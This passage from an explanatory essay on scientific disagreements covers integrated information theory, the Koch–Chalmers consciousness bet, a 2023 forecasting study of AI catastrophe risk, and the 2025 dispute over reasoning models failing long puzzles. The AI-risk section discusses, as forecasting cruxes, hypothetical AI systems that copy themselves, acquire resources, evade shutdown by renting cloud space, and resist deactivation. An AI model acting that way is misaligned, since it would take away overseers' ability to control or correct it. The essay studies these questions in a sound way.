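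The signatories praised the experimenters' skill but said that the predictions had little logical connection to the theory's core ideas. They objected to news coverage that, in their view, presented the theory as a leading one. They also considered its implications strange and dangerous, since it suggests that organoids grown in a dish and very early human fetuses are probably conscious, which could influence the law on research and abortion. They wrote that the theory deserved the label "pseudoscience" until someone could test it as a whole.

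Many replies were about the label "pseudoscience." In a comment quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), Chalmers said the theory had many problems but compared the accusation to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. He and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel both feared that policymakers would conclude that all consciousness research was pseudoscience. Hoel also went through the news articles cited in the letter and found that none of them called the theory "dominant" or "well-established." The field did take the theory seriously, since nearly half the respondents to a survey at its main conference had called it definitely or probably promising, according to Nautilus.

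Two years later, the signatories gave a fuller argument in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They argued that nobody can test the theory's central claim, that phi measures consciousness, because nobody can calculate phi for a human brain. That would require working out how every component constrains the brain's past and future states, at every scale from quantum particles to brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. Researchers can calculate phi exactly only for tiny idealized systems, such as a small grid of logic gates. The theory implies that such a grid can be conscious even when every gate is inactive, and no observation could show whether it is. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that research on brain complexity inspired by the theory is scientific, but they say it does not test the theory's core.

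The objection is strong, but a theory that can't be calculated exactly can still have testable consequences. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet losing it barely affects consciousness. Integrated information theory's explanation is that the cerebellum's modules work largely independently, so its phi is low. But scientists already knew the effect of losing the cerebellum, so explaining it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

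Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their theory explains consciousness in testable terms. They blamed the attack on a crisis in the dominant view of the mind, which holds that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs. Someone who holds that view will find a conscious but inactive grid absurd, while Tononi thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts can affect one another, whether or not they are doing anything useful. This disagreement is closer to a crux than anything the Cogitate team measured. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) found the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted, but Seth says they also found fault with the theory's defenders.

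If the predictions had little to do with the theory, as the letter argues, its supporters cannot cite the successful ones as evidence for it, and its critics cannot cite the missing synchrony as evidence against it.

### The bet

Koch and Chalmers made their bet in a bar in Bremen after a day of conference talks. Koch and Francis Crick had been looking for the "neural correlates of consciousness," the minimal brain activity sufficient for a particular experience. Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would find them within 25 years.

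By 2017 neither man could remember the exact terms. But the journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, and he found the cassette, as he recounted in New Scientist (2018). On the tape, Chalmers said the signature had to involve "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties," probably fewer than ten, and that it would be clear in 25 years.

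Even with the tape, Koch and Chalmers disagreed about what those words meant. Koch had become a supporter of integrated information theory and suggested that the hot zone at the back of the brain might qualify, with the connections between its neurons as the intrinsic property. Chalmers replied that phi belongs to a whole network, not to particular neurons, and questioned whether the hot zone was a small group. Koch countered that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic properties is hard to draw, because genes inside neurons help shape their connections. He also said that nobody yet knew whether a special kind of neuron was involved. Chalmers answered that "we don't know" was not good enough, because Koch needed a discovery by 2023. Koch agreed that such a discovery was unlikely.

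Koch and Chalmers never had to resolve the argument about intrinsic properties, because Koch lost the bet on a simpler requirement they both accepted, that the evidence be clear. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that Chalmers said on stage, "It's clear that things are not clear," and Koch agreed. Koch then gave Chalmers a 1978 Madeira.

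The two men had no arbiter, so the concession depended on Koch's honesty and on a result that was far from meeting the terms of the bet. If the Cogitate team had found everything Tononi predicted, Koch could have claimed victory while Chalmers insisted that a large network was not a small set of neurons. It also helped that the burden of proof was on Koch, so a messy result counted as a loss for him. That messy result also allowed both theories to survive, and Koch's preferred theory had more green marks than its rival on the night he lost.

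Chalmers's win showed that Koch had been too optimistic about the pace of discovery, but it did little to settle their larger disagreement. Chalmers argues that identifying the brain activity behind an experience would not explain why there is any experience at all. He could have lost the bet and kept that view, since, as he told New Scientist, finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation.

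The experiment took seven years from the first meeting to publication and involved 42 scientists, and Lau doubted that it had affected the theories. But it showed where each theory has to improve. Dehaene now has to explain the missing second burst, and Tononi has to explain the missing synchrony. The bet gave neither of them a problem like this to work on. The consortium released its full dataset for others to analyze and planned a second experiment, in which pictures appear while people play a video game. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Koch and Tononi, has since set out a way to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

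Koch also offered Chalmers a new bet, double or nothing, that scientists will have found a clear marker of consciousness by 2048. Koch is in effect staking a second case of wine to win back the first, so he breaks even on average if the probability of finding a marker by then is 50%. Chalmers accepted at once, saying that he hoped to lose but suspected he would win.

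## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of catastrophe, 2023

No experiment can test whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, and a bet would not help, because anyone who bet on extinction could never collect. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together people who disagreed about this risk. It asked them to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that they could learn something without waiting until 2100.

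The disagreement had emerged a year earlier in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction and had too little time to absorb them. The 2023 project gave a smaller group more time and help.

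### Eight weeks of discussion

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), called their two groups of 11 "skeptics" and "concerned." The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, though most expected very powerful AI within the century. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, the organizers started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the two medians do not show what forecasters or AI experts in general believe.

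The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts.

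The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Much of this movement had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited government and public reactions to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

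### Measuring how much a question matters

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and then chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how high each person should put the risk if it did not happen.

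They could do this because a consistent forecaster's possible future opinions must average out to the present one. In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who expected the average to come out lower would already have a reason to lower the 25%.

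The first measure, value of information, is how much a person can expect to learn about the catastrophe from the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on a logarithmic score, under which forecasters do better the more probability they gave to what actually happened. If new evidence moves someone from probability p to probability q, the expected improvement in the score, judged by the new probability, is

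D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers. In the example, with base-10 logarithms, D is 0.054 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the average is about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, so this crux provides about 5% of that value. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

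The example represents a typical participant's most informative question. The most informative question on the list was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. But that question differed from person to person, so no question resolving by 2030 was that informative for either group as a whole.

The median member of each group thought that answers to several popularly debated questions would provide no useful information about the risk. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and hit apps by itself, and whether the US government would require testing before release. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and the risk, and did not find 4% growth very surprising.

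Each group's best question was whether people like them would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants assumed that anything that convinced people they trusted would be good evidence, and were not planning simply to copy their peers. That assumption is reasonable, but these questions are poor cruxes because they don't specify what the evidence would be.

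### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

A question can be informative to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The second measure, value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. A positive value means they should end up closer together, and a negative value further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

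The best question by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild." It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

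The middle pair on this question consisted of a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no evaluator does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points. They seem to have measured it on the logarithmic scale, as 5.35% of the disagreement, and then taken 5.35% of 22.7.

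Whichever figure one uses, the reduction is small because the answer is more likely to be "no," which would bring the two closer but lower Yael's estimate by only 3.5 points. If something alarming happened and the answer were "yes," they would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes," but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, and even that tenfold increase would close less than one percentage point of the gap. Anyone who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A short-term crux can therefore close a large part of the gap only if it greatly reassures the concerned side, or if the skeptics turn out to be wrong about how likely a "yes" is.

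Some questions would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. The one that would widen it most was whether alignment researchers would change their minds. A concerned participant called Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if the researchers did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. A skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they could expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

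These figures are less precise than they look. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median answer was that such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour, the median fell to 17%, below their initial estimate of the risk, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested their rankings of the questions by repeatedly resampling the 11 people in each group. A few of the top questions kept their ranks, but much of the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise.

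### What drives the disagreement

The researchers considered four explanations. One, Alexander's, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. That was harder to believe after 31 or 80 hours of work. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post also noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only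 if many things go right.

The groups also often expected different things to happen by 2030, which might have explained their disagreement. For example, the median concerned participant gave METR's finding a 25% chance, while the median skeptic gave it 1%. But the researchers estimated that settling any one such question would remove only about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. A combination of surprising events might matter more, but the researchers did not ask what people would think if several happened.

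Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They also doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone. The median forecast that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics.

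The groups came closer to agreeing when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included lesser disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

| When AI first causes such a disaster | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

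(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The last row implies a 30% chance of disaster for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned, so the dispute is partly about timing. Several skeptics said they found even their own low estimates of extinction worrying, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk." Still, the long-run agreement is weaker evidence than the disagreement, because it depends on forecasts for the year 3023, and the researchers admit that nobody has shown they can forecast technology even over several decades.

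The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived. One of them, called Teshi, observed that both groups multiplied probabilities, but skeptics did so for the steps to extinction and concerned participants for the steps to survival. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, and each has an 18% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 91% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. These made-up numbers reproduce the two groups' starting medians. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the disagreement is about which list of steps describes the world, and neither group had a test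 for that.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too. Rosenberg and colleagues list the same issue for further research. Settling it would require having the same people debate a subject other than AI.

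They also mention that motivated reasoning may have played a part, but the project was not designed to measure it. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Questions that people read differently

Some of the disagreement may have come from the wording. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found several key terms ambiguous. One objected to the focus on extinction, which they considered about five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general. The same commenter asked whether AI would have "displaced humans" if people gradually merged with machines, or if they took advice from AI systems that faithfully served their interests. The 405-year gap between the two groups' dates is hard to interpret without an answer.

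Another commenter could not tell what METR would have to find. It might be enough for an AI system to avoid deactivation by renting space from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever someone deleted one. Or the system might have to break into secure computing centers and run there undetected, which the commenter thought would take a team of human engineers. The official criteria left the standard of "effectiveness" to the evaluator. If a model managed only the easier version, each side could claim the evidence supported its view.

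The wording of the question also affected participants' own forecasts. One skeptic raised an estimate partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died a century later. The skeptic then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. By comparison, the median skeptic's forecast changed by only 0.02 percentage points over the whole project.

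The researchers found that their questions were ambiguous. The risk "conditional on" an event can mean the effect of the event itself or everything its occurrence would reveal about the world. For example, a law regulating AI might reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. Most participants seem to have answered in the second sense. People also pictured different events when they read the same words. If a question described an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might imagine a minor laboratory result that barely met the criteria. They could then give very different answers even if they would react identically to the same actual event.

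### What has happened since

Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, but the earlier tournament has produced results. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Three of the questions concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (broad knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth concerned when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030.

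| Probability given to what actually happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For an onlooker who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress, Bayes' rule would raise trust in the experts from 50% to about 72% if the four results are treated as one surprise, with the average probabilities. Treating the results as independent would raise it to 98%, but they were not independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

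Although the experts had an advantage on some questions, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of existing trends.

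The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. This is only weak evidence about AI because the accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The results also do not compare the two groups from 2023, since the organizers recruited the concerned participants separately.

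Some advances in AI would do little to settle the 2023 dispute. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the open Hilbert or Millennium problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but neither group thought it would change the risk of catastrophe much. If it happened, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't.

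The question about METR, the best shared crux, remained unresolved in late 2026, with four years left. For a positive answer, an evaluator has to find all three abilities under real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them, so a high benchmark score would not be enough. If 2030 ends without such a finding, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at about 23%, and the skeptics expected to leave their estimates unchanged.

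### A joint statement without a test

In November 2025, members of two opposing teams also tried to narrow their differences by publishing a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* of what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo's team had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform society gradually, over decades, as electricity did.

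They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone developed strong AGI, their term for a very capable and general form of AI. If strong AGI arrived in the near future, they agreed, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to detect a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. They left open how soon strong AGI would arrive and how much the obstacles that slow other technologies would slow this one.

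Their disagreement was therefore mostly about whether and when a condition would be met. In the 2023 project, by contrast, both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 and disagreed about how dangerous it would be. This difference should make the newer dispute easier to settle, but the statement listed shared beliefs without setting out a test or odds. Both sides also agreed that models would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks and that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks, so neither outcome would count against either side.

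## The 2025 dispute over whether reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles grew past a certain size. Skeptics and optimists argued over the result in papers and blog posts but never agreed on a test.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of "thinking" before they answer. Researchers had mostly tested them on math and coding problems, but in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple suspected contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American math competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. The team therefore chose four puzzles that it could make longer without changing the rules.

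| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n+1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
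| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but on larger ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move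 River Crossing puzzle, making its first error as early as move four. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds."

Marcus wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that can't play Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

### A joke with real objections

The most popular reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen soon explained that the paper was a joke. In a passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he recalled a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality. He realized he had "messed up" because what he had meant as "obvious satire"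 looked like real work. According to The Decoder, he told readers that going viral was "kind of scary." In November, Shin (2025) still presented the paper as genuine research by Anthropic staff in a write-up of a journal club's discussion, then posted a correction six days later.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the reply "an error-ridden joke" and said that Apple's result still looked basically correct. The reply contained errors, some of which Lawsen corrected. But serious critics raised the same objections, and the motives of the person checking a puzzle don't affect whether it has a solution.

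The strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Apple used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, which cannot get more than five pairs across. The program had therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

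In a later version of the paper, Apple dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and said this did not affect its findings, because the models it tested had mostly failed at three pairs already. That defense is fair for those models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with Apple's three-pair puzzle, which used a two-person boat, so the early failure was not a limit on reasoning models in general.

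The objection about output length was only partly right. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000 per attempt. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but thirteen need about 82,000. Apple later removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that a length limit therefore could not explain the overall pattern, and Lawsen acknowledged in the corrected version of his paper that the collapse came well before the limit.

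Lawsen suggested instead that models were choosing to stop early. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, found some evidence for this when he reproduced part of the experiment. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) reports that from nine disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then list the wrong moves without working through them. This explains the drop in thinking well, but not the failures at eight disks, where Apple found that the first error typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, which should have removed any reason to cut the answer short, but it still began to fail at around eight disks.

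The last objection was that Apple measured the wrong thing by making models write out every move, not that its measurements were inaccurate. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. Few people on either side doubted that models could write the program. Marcus replied that a model might copy one from the web without understanding the puzzle, and both he and Apple compared the test to a math exam that requires students to integrate by hand. Chan answered that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either and would write a program instead.

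### How small errors add up

A model can fail at a long task even if it rarely errs on any one step. Suppose it makes each Hanoi move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent. Its probability of solving an n-disk puzzle is then p^(2^n − 1). Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a model that is 99.9% accurate per move solves the puzzle about 36% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
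|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | practically 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, its success rate would appear to collapse between five and nine disks, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

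Apple's own numbers roughly fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve nine disks 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, and Apple reported that it collapsed at nine. Optimists can point to an error rate of under 1% per move and a model that would probably solve eight disks at least once in ten tries, while skeptics can reply that it would almost never do so ten times in a row, at a task that, as Marcus noted, conventional software has done since about 1957.

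But the errors were not really independent. If they were, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average, regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits such data poorly.

They proposed a different explanation. To choose the next move, a model needs to attend to only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small inaccuracies build up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

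accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose we choose r so that a model completes 1,023 moves 36% of the time, as in the earlier example. The model would then complete 255 moves 99.9% of the time, compared with 77% if its errors were independent. Accuracy stays almost perfect for longer and then falls faster, which makes an accumulation of small errors look even more like a sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, asking three models for the first c moves. They labeled the disks in random order so that models could not reproduce a memorized solution, and supplied a rule that determined every move. Accuracy still fell as c grew, in line with the formula. They concluded that the drop was not a failure of reasoning, because following the rule required none.

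Their formula has two adjustable numbers, so a good fit does not rule out other explanations. The formula also completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on adding long numbers, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths, which sounds more like the inconsistency Apple described. When the researchers made the model follow one method, the formula worked again.

Apple had tried to rule out chance as a cause of the collapse. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the team ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness turned off. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier, at eight disks. This shows that random picking did not cause the collapse, but the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe arises inside the model's calculations and would remain in this test.

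### Newer models

By 2026, researchers had found ways for models to complete much longer puzzles without tools. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested GPT-5.2 (since superseded) and three other models on Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for each move in a separate request that showed only the current position.

In Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. Errors at that rate would ruin a long run, but asking for each move several times and taking the majority answer fixes this. If a model is right 92% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 98% of the time, and more votes raise this further. In Checker Jumping, the models were almost always right on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps", where voting makes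 the results worse. If a model is right 40% of the time and keeps giving the same wrong answer, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and they combined predictions from neighboring positions.

| GPT-5.2's success at Checker Jumping | Voting on single moves | With eight-move lookahead |
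|---|---|---|
| 13 checkers per side (195 moves) | 20% | 100% |
| 14 (224 moves) | 100% | 100% |
| 15 (255 moves) | 0% | 100% |
| 16 (288 moves) | 96% | 100% |
| 17 (323 moves) | 0% | 80% |

Neither camp's simplest explanation, a uniform error rate or a limit on the puzzle complexity a model can handle, would produce the 100%, then 0%, then 96% in the middle column. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they are not a feature of the puzzle itself. Skeptics can point out that the model is consistently wrong in places nobody would predict, which supports Marcus's complaint that users have to test everything. But the same model solved the puzzles once the researchers changed how they asked, which optimists can cite in its favor.

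### What a joint test could have settled

The two camps could have dealt with most of the technical objections before anyone ran a model. They would have had to agree on at least these points:

| Design choice | Possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Solvable puzzles | A program first confirms that each puzzle has a solution |
| Length | The full answer takes up no more than half the token limit |
| Giving up | Attempts that the model abandons count separately from wrong moves |
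| Form of the answer | Every model tries a full list, short installments and a program |
| Scoring | Report accuracy per move and the position of the first error, as well as complete solutions |
| Supplied algorithm | It determines each move, so that the model has nothing left to search for |
| Memorization | Each puzzle also appears under unfamiliar names |

The last two would have helped both sides. The procedure Apple supplied for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, so models still had to find the solution, and we can learn little from their failure about whether they can follow instructions. But Chan found evidence for the skeptics. Models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he called it by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals," which suggests they had partly memorized the answer.

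The camps could also have preregistered a forecast of each model's success on puzzles of seven to ten disks, based on its errors on puzzles of up to six, and agreed that results far below the forecast would count for the skeptics. This would have tested Apple's most interesting claim, that something new goes wrong on larger puzzles.

Chan and Marcus would still have disagreed about what counts as reasoning. Chan wanted to judge models together with their tools, and he said that even a real limit on carrying out thousands of steps by hand would be "a very different claim" from an inability to reason, so a perfect version of Apple's experiment would not have changed his mind. Marcus counted success with code as a victory for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, so he would not have been swayed by a perfect set of programs.

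They came closer to a crux when they discussed what the puzzles imply for other work. Marcus asked why anyone would trust a model with military strategy or molecular biology if it can't reliably execute Hanoi. Chan thought the important question was how well a model's learned strategies carry over to tasks people care about. They could have tested this by checking whether, among models of similar overall ability, those that make fewer errors on long puzzles also complete long practical tasks more reliably.

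## The bet on five image prompts, 2022–2025

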